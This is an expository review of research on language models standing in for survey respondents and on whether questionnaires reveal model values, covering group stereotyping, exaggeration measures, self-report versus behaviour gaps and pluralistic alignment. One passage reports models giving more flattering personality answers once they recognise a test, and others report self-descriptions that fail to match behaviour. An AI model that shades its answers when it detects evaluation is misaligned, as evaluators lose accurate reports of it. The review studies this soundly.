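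*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 American participants and 16 identities. Members of each group answered open questions, and outsiders answered as if they were members. In July and August 2023, four models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions from the group's perspective, with 100 replies for each group. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' replies were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

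When asked what it is like to have a given identity in America today, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On political questions, they were closer to the outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for a non-binary person, 27 each for a person with impaired vision and a member of Generation Z, 26 for a woman, and only 15 for a White person. For example, when GPT-4 gave a view on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it dwelt on not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

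These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the six comparisons in each set measure the same replies in different ways. Still, the pattern fits the explanation reasonably well. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, so other people write much of the text that does mention it. Others also often write about non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

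A second experiment replaced the label in the prompt with a name. An author's name often appears next to a text, so a name such as Darnell Pierre should be more closely linked to what Black men write than the label "Black man" is. For Black men and Black women, names often brought the replies closer to those of group members, but a gap remained, and there were exceptions such as Black men in Llama 2. Names helped less for White men and White women. The explanation doesn't easily account for this, because "White person" was the label with the most outsider-like replies to the first question. Perhaps a common White name is a weak signal of race to a model. Neither experiment examined the training text, so the evidence for this mechanism remains indirect.

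### What a label brings to the answer

A label can also affect an answer by pulling it away from the topic and towards the group's best-known traits. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call the result a *caricature* and measure it in two steps. They generate 100 replies with both a persona and a topic, others with the topic alone, and others with the persona alone. A classifier first tries to tell the replies with the persona from those that have only the topic. If it can't, there is no caricature. The second step calculates

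exaggeration = (c(both) − c(topic))/(c(persona) − c(topic)),

where c measures how far a set of replies leans towards the words typical of the persona and away from those typical of the topic. A value of 0 means that the reply is as much about the topic as if the prompt had named no persona. At 1, it reads like a reply about the persona with no topic at all.

In one example, GPT-4 kept to the subject when asked to write about computers and electronics as "a person", but wrote mainly about identity when asked to write as a non-binary person. Across the tests, the groups GPT-4 caricatured most were political groups and marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and it caricatured more on general, uncontroversial topics than on specific ones. The measure needs no human answers, so it is easy to use on open-ended text, but it can't show that the replies differ from what real members of the group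 would write.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, did compare models with people, using the likelihood ratio and Bordalo's model. They took ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Respondents place themselves on a scale, usually from 1 to 7, and then place the two parties on it. Six models, all from 2024 or earlier, placed the parties too. The researchers estimated the exaggeration γ from

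guess for Republicans = (1 + γ) · Republicans' average − γ · Democrats' average.

A γ of 0 means the guess is accurate, and a positive γ means it places Republicans further from Democrats than they really are. The average γ was 0.44 for people. Among the models, it ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, with GPT-4 at 0.89. If Republicans really averaged 4.5 and Democrats 3.5, people would place Republicans at 4.94, GPT-4 would place them at 5.39, and Gemini at 6.16.

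Some of this exaggeration may not be an error, because the question asks where the *party* stands, and a party's programme can be more extreme than its voters. But people answered the same question, so this can't explain why the models exaggerated more than people did. A questionnaire on moral values gave weaker results, with γ between −0.33 and 0.90.

The researchers also tested whether the models' errors were larger for more distinctive answers, as Bordalo's model predicts. On the election questions, the effect was positive in 10 of 12 combinations of model and party, but its standard deviation was also larger than its average in 10 of the 12. The evidence that models exaggerate party positions is therefore stronger than the evidence that distinctiveness causes the exaggeration.

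Exaggerations in opposite directions can cancel out in a national total. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 simulate voters in the 2020 American election. Between 57% and 58% of the simulated voters chose Joe Biden, compared with 59% in the survey. On ten other topics, the match was far worse and varied between groups. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence was 0.25 for White respondents, 0.55 for Democrats and 0.63 for Black respondents. These figures don't show which errors were stereotypes, but they do show that an accurate total is weak evidence that the answers for each group are accurate.

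Newer models also add stereotyped details to what they know about a person. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested twelve models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on 150 invented users and measured how often the models inferred too much about them. The rate was 44.8% for users who fitted a stereotype, 43.9% for neutral users and 37.0% for users who defied one. All twelve models did this more often for users who fitted a stereotype than for users who defied one. Most of the excess inferences were plain fabrications, but stereotypes made up 12.7 of the 44.8 percentage points for users who fitted a stereotype and 7.6 of the 37.0 for users who defied one. These results support the idea that labels lead models to stereotype, but the study tested how models profile users and did not measure the effect on survey answers.

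### The pull towards a single answer

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that training itself leads models to portray groups as less varied than they are, because it rewards a model for producing the more likely text. In their data, all four models gave less varied replies than people on nearly every measure and question. In 100 replies, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five answer categories. When asked about being non-binary, models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns, while non-binary participants described more varied experiences, including using both "he" and "they". Part of the difference in categories may arise because participants classified their own replies, while GPT-3.5 classified the models' replies.

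The argument about training is weaker than the evidence of flattening. Cross-entropy, the error that models minimise when they learn from text, is lowest when a model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. If 45% of relevant texts continue with "never", the best probability for "never" is 45%, not 100%. The later stages of training are a more likely cause, given the collapse of OpenAI's tuned model in OpinionQA and the rising error across OLMo 2's training stages. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) also attributes the loss of differences between cultures to post-training and to fine-tuning on surveys. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson included a model whose developers had removed moralising replies from its training examples, and its answers were flat too. Safety training is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but the model had still learned from examples of chatbot replies,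 which could still have contributed.

A model that understates the variation within groups can exaggerate the differences between them, even if it doesn't stereotype. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement. If a model always gives each group's typical answer, 100% of its answers for the first group will agree and 0% for the second, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 100. If the groups are equally large, group membership explains 1% of the variation in the real answers and all of the variation in the model's.

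This matters for the clearest recent evidence of exaggeration, the July 2026 comparison of four models with lookup tables. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in people's answers and in models' answers is explained by a trait such as political leaning. In the General Social Survey, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but in the models' answers it explained up to about 67%. The models exaggerated the influence of nearly every trait on nearly every question, in both the American and the international data. The more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so at least as much as the small Llama model.

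Chen and colleagues call their measure a stereotyping index, but it can't distinguish stereotyping from collapse. A model that gives the same answer to everyone with the same profile will score high even if that answer is always the typical one. The finding still matters for comparing groups. When the researchers used the models to find the group with the strongest views on a question, the models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large and picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

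These results seem to contradict the studies in which models made groups too similar, partly because the studies used different measures. A model's answers can vary very little overall while nearly all of that variation follows the labels in the prompt. But this doesn't explain gaps between groups that are too large in absolute terms. The choice of labels may matter more. Chen and colleagues' American profiles included party and political views, which people strongly associate with opinions, while the studies that found groups too similar used traits such as age, employment and marital status. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of label with the same models, questions and measures.

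### How much truth there is in a stereotype

A defender of group prompting could reply that exaggeration starts from real differences. Bordalo and colleagues call this the *kernel of truth*. In their model, if each higher answer is more distinctive of one group than the last, people get the direction of the difference right and only overstate its size. A researcher who only wants to know which party favours public health insurance more could then use an AI model that exaggerates.

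The party positions support this reply, since γ was positive on the election questions for all six models. Other evidence goes against it. Models that only stretched real differences would still put groups in the right order, but Chen and colleagues found that models often picked the wrong group. Some of those mistakes involve groups that hardly differ, where a small error changes the ranking. But in up to 41% of cases on the international questions, the models produced a split between groups that does not exist among people.

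*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of error most directly. It compared how people and models interpret arbitrary, free-form material, and how they think other groups interpret it. When guessing other groups' views, people exaggerated real differences, but the models produced stereotypes with no basis in the human answers. Models may well invent less in surveys, because the questions are more familiar and training text contains plenty of real information about parties and religions. But the Russian example suggests that they sometimes invent differences there too.

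Even a stereotype based on a real difference between groups doesn't help a model reproduce a group's answers. In the worked example, weekly attendance is four times as common in the group as outside it, but a model that answers "weekly" is wrong about 80% of the members.

### Remedies

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. Jeoung and colleagues tried warning the model about exaggerating a group's distinctive traits, asking it for reasons, and, in a second round, giving it the warning and having it revise its answer. They measured the effect with κ, the model's likelihood ratio for its most distinctive answer divided by the share of the group that really gives this answer. In the attendance example, the real answers have a κ of 20 (4/0.2) and the partly stereotyped ones about 250. The table shows the averages for the election questions, where people's own answers have a κ of 17.8.

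| Model | No remedy | Warning | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

κ fell a great deal for the four models that started with high values. It hardly changed for the other two, except that it rose for Llama 3 8B with the warning or the revision. These two had started below the human value, even though they exaggerated the parties' average positions more than people did. A low κ therefore doesn't prove that a model is accurate, and a model could lower its κ just by spreading its answers more evenly. To show that the warning works, a study would have to measure whether the answers moved closer to the real ones.

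Asking for variety has the same problem. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.4 its word choice was as varied as people's, but only because some of the text was nonsense, and it was still less varied than people on the three other measures. They also found that, in three of the four models, the most varied replies came from random personas of at least five sentences, with details such as a pet or a favourite meal, rather than from personas based on race, gender or age. This is useful for brainstorming, where no particular group has to be represented. But the researchers didn't compare these replies with human answers, so the extra variety may not match that of any real population.

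The evidence for stated shares is better. In the comparison with repeated role-play described earlier, Gong and colleagues found that stated shares changed the spread of GPT-4o-mini's answers and also brought the average answer closer to the human one in 1,222 of 1,680 cases (73%). The error in the average was smaller by 10.4% of the scale. Role-play had therefore got groups' average answers wrong as well as making the groups too uniform. The gain can't be credited to less stereotyping alone, because a model that always repeats a group's typical answer also gets the average wrong. Stated shares also don't provide individual respondents, which some studies need.

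For those studies, the most promising remedy is to replace the demographic label with information about a real person. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest using interview transcripts instead, and Gong and colleagues cite 2024 work by Park and colleagues on simulations with detailed personas. A transcript gives the model a person's own words, which should help if the problem comes from text written by outsiders. It can also include facts that contradict the stereotype. In *The Personalization Mirage*, models made fewer stereotyped inferences about users who defied a stereotype, but still made some.

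*The Limits of Simulated Societies* suggests that the collapse towards consensus may gradually disappear as prompts move from demographic traits to full biographies, but its testing goes no further than structured personas. A fair test would describe the same people to the model first with demographic labels and then with interviews, and compare both the accuracy for individuals and the differences between groups. The interviews would also have to leave out the topics of the survey questions. If a person mentions going to church every Sunday, for example, the model already has the answer to a question about attendance.

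## Whether questionnaire answers reveal a model's values

Researchers can ask a model to answer as a Russian or a Catholic would, then check its answers against those of real Russians and Catholics. If the prompt doesn't specify whose views to give, the answers are treated as evidence about the model itself, and researchers have no other answers to check them against. To support a claim such as "this model has secular values", they therefore need to show that the model's answers stay the same when the form of the test changes, and that they fit what it writes in free text and what it does or recommends. They also need to show that the questions measure the same thing in models as in people.

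### Stability

A model can answer consistently in one test format and still appear different in another. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 240 statements about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and 60 multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times, always in a new conversation. The models' scores correlated at 0.965 or more from run to run, but their rankings on the statements were unrelated to their rankings on the scenarios, with an average correlation of −0.07.

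Rewording a prompt changes models' questionnaire answers more than their choices in concrete situations. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried five wordings of each prompt in *Knowing But Not Doing*. Models' scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% on average, and their choices in everyday dilemmas by 2.5%.

### Forced choices and free text

Few users ask a chatbot to pick a point between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", but 22 of the 25 survey-based studies that Libovický lists had the model answer in a fixed format, such as an option or a number.

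In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this restriction on ten models that are now old. They used the political compass test, which has 62 statements and no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options but did not insist on a choice, four of the models never picked one, and the most compliant model did so for 76% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the replies that did not pick an option. The model argued for both sides in 63 of them and refused to answer in only 6. A forced answer may therefore express a position the model would not otherwise take. Some models also needed more forcing than others. Adding "or I will lose my job" made the Llama 2 models less likely to choose an option, and GPT-4 hardly ever chose one with any prompt.

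Röttger and colleagues then used ten prompts to have GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write free text, such as a blog post, about each statement. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did so on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement. Most changes were to the right on economic questions and in a libertarian direction on social ones.

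Changes that all go in one direction look more like a habit of answering than a different set of opinions. A model may tend to agree with a statement when it picks an option, or to object when it writes an essay. The researchers noticed the second habit, and 79% of the free-text answers they checked by hand disagreed with the statement. The two formats conflict, but the experiment can't show which is closer to how the model usually treats a topic. The free-text answers were also constrained, because the prompts demanded a clear stance. Even in free text, a different prompt reversed GPT-3.5's position on 13 statements and Mistral's on 10.

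Most experiments on newer models compare a model's questionnaire answers with what it recommends or chooses in a described situation, instead of studying its opinions as earlier experiments did.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which show in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to models, treating the general principles a model states as its stated preferences and its decisions in detailed scenarios as its revealed preferences.

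*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power. It repeated the question for each of 132 combinations of a country and a topic, such as work in India. In a separate task, the models chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one opposing it. The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model.

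Shen and colleagues consider this gap substantial. However, between 70% and 80% of all the models' responses were "agree". Two sets of random answers that were each 75% "agree" would conflict 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), so the models were much more consistent than chance. Some of the conflicts may also come from the test, because a language model wrote the actions and reviewers judged 88% of a sample correct. In one conflict, a model rejected social power at work in India but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and set deadlines, as most managers do.

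Huang and colleagues had ten models and 47 Americans fill in a standard 40-item questionnaire on ten basic values, then choose among four actions in dilemmas based on Reddit posts. The values they stated and the values behind their choices correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. People also describe their own decisions imperfectly. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), some participants relied on very few features of a case when they made decisions but named more of them as important. A gap between stated and revealed values in models therefore doesn't by itself show that questionnaires work worse for them than for people.

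The ten models also made nearly identical choices, so there was almost no variation between them for a questionnaire to predict. The correlation between any two models' choices was at least 0.99, compared with a range of −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people.

Choosing from a list is still different from what chatbots do for users. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) therefore had 25 models give advice in their own words. They took statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and turned them into 2,262 dilemmas. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged this dilemma advised waiting, while the model Grok 4 advised booking.

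To compare advice with questionnaire answers, the researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that an obviously right answer could not explain the advice. All 25 models scored in the lower half of the questionnaire's impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This contrast is weak evidence, because the writers of a dilemma decide how tempting each option is. Better evidence comes from the rankings, in which the models that scored higher on a trait in the questionnaire were often not the ones whose advice showed more of it.

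Contreras found the same with statements designed for chatbots. He collected 2,500 free-text replies from his 25 models, and 151 people rated a sample of them on five traits. Three AI models rated all the replies. The table shows how strongly the measures correlated across models.

| Trait | Questionnaire and human ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
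| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Because the human ratings contain errors, even a perfect questionnaire would have reached only 0.55 to 0.78, but the actual average was far lower, at 0.09. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people and AI raters agreed well on which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. With only 25 models, the figures for single traits are uncertain. The traits also concern style and caution rather than religion or family, so the results are indirect evidence about value surveys. They also give reason for caution in studies that use AI models as judges, because on responsiveness the questionnaire agreed much better with the AI ratings (0.53) than with the human ones.

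Other experiments are more favourable to questionnaires. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, they chose one of two tasks and carried it out. When a model made the same choice twice, it rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests how both results can be true. A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour to some extent (0.24), but other models' answers about themselves predicted that behaviour better (0.35). Questions about "capable AI agents in general" predicted it about as well as questions about the model itself. Self-descriptions thus seem to contain some information about what chatbots tend to do, but very little about how one chatbot differs from another. If value surveys work the same way, they are better evidence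 for a leaning that most models share than for a ranking of models.

### More flattering answers in a recognisable test

Social desirability bias affects models as well as people. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) found it in several models that are now out of date. The study used a 100-item test of the *Big Five*, the personality traits that psychologists measure most often: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each conversation contained 1 to 20 items.

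When the number of items rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's average score on a five-point scale increased from 3.64 to 4.41 for agreeableness and fell from 2.87 to 2.02 for neuroticism. Across the five traits, its scores moved in the flattering direction by 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. A person with an average score who moved that far would overtake about 38% of the population. Going from 1 item to 10 shifted the scores by 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

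Salecha and colleagues think the answers shift because the models recognise the test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey, its answers shifted about as much as with five items, even with only one item in the prompt. The shift therefore probably doesn't come only from earlier answers influencing later ones. Reversing the wording of every item reduced the shift to 0.54 standard deviations, so a tendency to agree could explain only part of it.

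The answers to single items are not necessarily the honest ones. When GPT-4 was given one item at a time, its scores on four of the five traits were between 2.87 and 3.31, close to the middle of the scale, which may only mean that the model gave noncommittal answers.

The researchers expect the same bias on other well-known questionnaires in which some answers look better than others. Parts of the World Values Survey fit this description, such as the question of whether cheating on taxes is justifiable. The risk is greatest when a model gets the whole questionnaire in one conversation, which is often necessary for studying how its answers correlate. The bias was stronger in larger and more recent models, so current models may show more of it.

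### Human scales in models

A questionnaire scale adds up the answers to several questions because people who score high on one tend to score high on the others. Researchers find such groups of questions with *factor analysis*, a method for identifying a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between many answers. If models' answers to the same questions don't correlate, a model's total score has no clear meaning.

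According to Contreras, several studies between 2023 and 2025 found that the Big Five do not hold together. Models agreed with too many statements, the five expected groups of questions failed to appear, and the human factor model fitted the answers poorly. The scales nevertheless looked reliable by the usual measure, *Cronbach's alpha*. In its standardised form it is

α = k · r/(1 + (k − 1) · r),

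where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. Alpha rises with the number of questions. Salecha and colleagues report an alpha above 0.93 for their 100 items together, but an average correlation of only 0.12 would be enough to produce 0.93. A high alpha therefore can't show that a test measures five separate traits, or that they are the same traits as in people.

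One response to the poor fit of human concepts is to build scales for models from scratch, as Contreras did. His statements formed five groups that differed from the Big Five and were almost the same in each half of the data. The models' scores on these groups still did not match their behaviour. Ill-fitting human concepts are therefore not the only problem, and a test can pass every internal check yet be a poor guide to behaviour.

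Value surveys have a similar weakness. Researchers already disagree about whether the scales of the World Values Survey are comparable between countries, and the correlation tests described earlier showed patterns in models' answers unlike those in people's. Some questions also have no real equivalent for a model. Libovický left out questions about income, health and personal experience, and changed "your life" to "human life" in others. The self-expression axis of the cultural map includes happiness and willingness to sign a petition. A model that says it has signed a petition moves the same distance on the map as an American who says so, even though only the American is reporting something she did.

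### Values in real conversations

Researchers can avoid questionnaires by looking at what a model writes for its users. Anthropic did this with more than 300,000 conversations in which its chatbot Claude dealt with subjective matters. IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion* reports that Anthropic's researchers identified 3,307 distinct values in Claude's replies. These included practical values, such as clarity and professionalism, and ethical ones, such as honesty and preventing harm.

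These observations come from ordinary use, so forced choices and recognisable tests can't distort them. But users influence them heavily. Claude usually supported the values users brought up, and often repeated their terms in conversations about topics such as authenticity or personal growth. A count of Claude's values therefore partly reflects its users. If more users asked for help with business plans, professionalism would presumably rise in the ranking without any change to the model.

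The conversations in which Claude strongly resisted a request are more informative, because it could not have taken the values it expressed from the user. They made up about 3% of the total and mostly involved requests that broke the company's rules. Claude often appealed to honesty, ethical integrity or the prevention of harm. This is good evidence of how the model responds to requests for harmful or deceptive material, but little evidence of its views on divorce, religion or trust in strangers.

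The method also has no human baseline. Nobody has recorded thousands of people giving advice in the same conversations, so the study can't show whether Claude appeals to honesty more often than an American or a Japanese adviser would.

### Human choices as the baseline

Another alternative still compares models with humans, but on decisions instead of opinions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) presented nine models with pairs of patients who both needed the one available kidney. The human choices came from three earlier experiments with the same pairs. According to ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026), the team presented the study at a conference in June 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025.

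In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly sided with the majority of people and favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They were less consistent on dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer. People disagreed with one another much more, with about 17% of human choices going against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for individual models.

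A second experiment tested how people and models weigh one trait against another. It compared every pair among eight patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and health. All the models agreed with the 289 human participants on which two patients had the strongest claim and which two had the weakest. In ranking the other four, many models relied on a single trait. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the one who rarely drank. People generally put age first too, but they might still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. But two Gemini models ranked all eight patients in the same order as people did.

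A survey that asked about each trait separately would probably not show how respondents weigh the traits against each other. Two respondents can agree that a patient's age and drinking should both matter, and still choose different patients when the two considerations conflict.

The team also added the option of flipping a coin. People used it for nearly all the pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still far less than people. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

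Further training on human decisions improved the models' predictions of people's choices more than their predictions of people's hesitation. After the researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, the best of them predicted 77% of the same people's other choices, up from 58%. A simple decision tree reached 78%. When flipping a coin was also an option, the trained models used it, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had made a choice. They also missed over three quarters of the cases in which people flipped the coin.

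These are still hypothetical choices from a short list, so they share some of the weaknesses of questionnaires. The participants also came mainly from Western societies and were not a random sample of any country. The data can show that a model weighs drinking more heavily than these few hundred people did, but unlike surveys with representative national samples, they can't show whether the model is closer to Iraqis or to Swedes.

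Taubenfeld and colleagues used an even smaller human baseline, with ten people per dilemma. If the public is evenly split on a dilemma, the share among ten people will differ from the true figure by more than 12 percentage points on average. The baseline is more reliable where nearly everyone agrees. On dilemmas where at least eight of the ten people gave the same advice, some of the best models still leaned toward the opposite advice in 15% to 20% of cases.

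### The case for surveys

Surveys take much less work than these alternatives. Anyone can give a new model the World Values Survey in an afternoon and compare its answers with those of more than 60 countries, while Taubenfeld and colleagues needed more than 22,000 human judgements for four traits. Researchers can also repeat a survey on every new model, with the same questions and settings, to track changes over time. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the political compass test on similar grounds. It acknowledges that fixed options miss much of what a model might say, but treats them as a consistent basis for comparing many models.

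A defender could also point out that surveys record what people say, not what they do, so comparing Iraqis' answers with a model's is fair whether or not the answers match behavior. This argument works for claims about answers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what advice a chatbot will give, which is the usual reason for worrying about its values.

Some results also recur across tests and wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts* cites a 2024 study by Rozado in which models' political leanings stayed in the same direction across many questionnaires. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice test, although their exact positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

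Agreement between questionnaires is weaker evidence than it seems, because a habit such as agreeing with statements can affect all of them in the same way. A lean is more convincing if it also appears in free text. The two models' libertarian lean on social questions is therefore better supported than their left-wing lean on economic ones, because the social lean was stronger in free text and the economic lean was weaker.

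## Whether a model should match the population

Most chatbots lean towards self-expression values, but this is a fault only if their developers wanted them to answer as the public does. If a system is built to predict survey results, any gap between its answers and the public's is an error. An assistant that talks to millions of people may instead be meant to lay out several views, decline to take sides, or follow principles that its developer has written down.

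Santurkar and colleagues warned against treating OpinionQA as a target. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should sometimes try to raise scores on such benchmarks, depending on what the model is for. It distinguishes three ways in which a model can accommodate people who disagree.

### Three kinds of pluralism

An *Overton pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. To score a reply, researchers need a list of reasonable answers. They can then check how many the reply covers and whether it adds unreasonable ones.

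A survey can help draw up the list, but someone still has to choose a cut-off. In Iraq, 11% of people say that "most people can be trusted", so the view counts as reasonable there with a cut-off of 10% but not with one of 15%. Above the cut-off the percentages don't matter, so a reply that presents both views does equally well in Iraq and the United States. This risks false balance, in which a marginal view gets the same space as a common one. The model could state how much support each view has, though Sorensen and colleagues note that models were poor at this in 2024.

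A *steerable* model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies. Group prompting tests this ability, and the model's default answers don't affect the score. Developers have to decide which perspectives to allow. Broad group labels also tend to produce stereotyped answers.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, and the alignment score measures how closely a model does this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as widely used tests of distributional pluralism.

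One model may not be able to do all of this at once. If a chatbot responds to the trust question by explaining both views, it gives no single answer to count.

Ordinary chatbot training may improve one kind of pluralism while harming another. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions on GlobalOpinionQA. With tuning, the Jensen-Shannon distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Both models are now old. *Reflections and New Directions* cites a 2024 argument that such training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long replies usually include several perspectives. Developers can also train for Overton pluralism directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that teaches a single small model to present several defensible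 views. An earlier system needed a group of models and another one to summarise their answers.

### The case for a population target

A chatbot's answers on divorce or immigration reach millions of people who had no say in them. The developer's staff and the people it hires to rate answers have far more influence over what the chatbot says. Sorensen and colleagues cite experiments in which opinionated advice from models affected users' judgements, so a small group's views could spread through a chatbot. A survey with a random sample, by contrast, gives everyone in the population a known chance of taking part, and outsiders can check the results.

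Sorensen and colleagues also criticise the usual way of training on human ratings, which fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement as noise. If 60% of raters prefer one side's answer and 40% prefer the other's, the model may learn to give the first answer every time. A model trained to match the population would give the second answer 40% of the time.

The developer still chooses the population, the survey and the questions, and could choose the ones that suit it. But outsiders can see and challenge these choices more easily than the habits of a few hundred raters.

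### The case against it

Majorities can be wrong, and a model that copies the public will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people express it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest allowing only reasonable answers and matching the population within those limits. This would solve much of the problem, but the limits can't come from the survey, so someone has to decide which popular opinions the model should leave out.

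Countries also differ from each other, so a model can't match them all. For example, 40% of Americans trust most people, compared with 11% of Iraqis. If the target were the whole world, weighting countries by population would let India and China dominate the result, while weighting them equally would make one Icelander count as much as thousands of Indians. If the model instead matched the user's own country, a gay user in a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality would mostly get disapproval.

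Another objection is that survey answers are not carefully thought out. People answer dozens of questions in one sitting, some on subjects they have rarely thought about, and their answers change with the wording and the presence of an interviewer. This is a good reason not to treat the percentages as the public's settled views, but a weaker reason to prefer the ratings developers already use, since a rater's quick choice between two replies is not obviously more thought out.

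The hardest objection to answer is that drawing an opinion at random helps no user. About 40% of Americans trust most people and 60% do not. If a chatbot answered the trust question in those proportions, someone who asked twice would get contradictory answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Its answers would represent the public only across thousands of conversations, which no single user sees. A defender could have the model report the percentages instead. That would be useful, but the model would then be describing public opinion rather than drawing an answer from it at random.

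For an assistant, this objection seems decisive against sampling. But a developer can still use the survey to find widely held views that the model leaves out or treats unfairly.

### Written rules and public input

A developer can instead write rules for contested questions, for example that the model should describe the main positions fairly and keep its own opinion out of the reply. The distance between a model's answers and survey results can't show whether the model follows such a rule. A better test would be to give the model matching requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay supporting abortion and one for an essay opposing it, and compare the quality of the two essays.

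The public could also help to choose the rules or judge the replies. Sorensen and colleagues propose a test with a *jury*, a group of people who each rate the model's replies. Jurors say how well a reply serves them, whereas survey respondents give their own opinion on the topic. A *welfare function* then combines the ratings:

w = [(1/n) · Σ u(i)^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

where u(i) is the rating from juror i, n is the number of jurors, and α sets how much weight goes to the least satisfied. At α = 0 the result is the ordinary average. At α = 1, where the formula needs a special case, it is the geometric mean. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts.

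Suppose 60% of jurors hold one view and 40% hold the opposite view. Each juror rates a reply that takes their side at 0.9, one that takes the other side at 0.1, and one that explains both views at 0.55. By the ordinary average, the reply that takes the majority's side scores slightly higher than the balanced reply, at 0.58 against 0.55. At α = 1, the majority-side reply scores only 0.37, so the balanced reply scores higher. A model that copied the survey shares would take the majority's side 60% of the time and the minority's side 40% of the time. Its average rating would be 0.52, lower than that of either other policy, even though the distribution of its answers would match the public's exactly.

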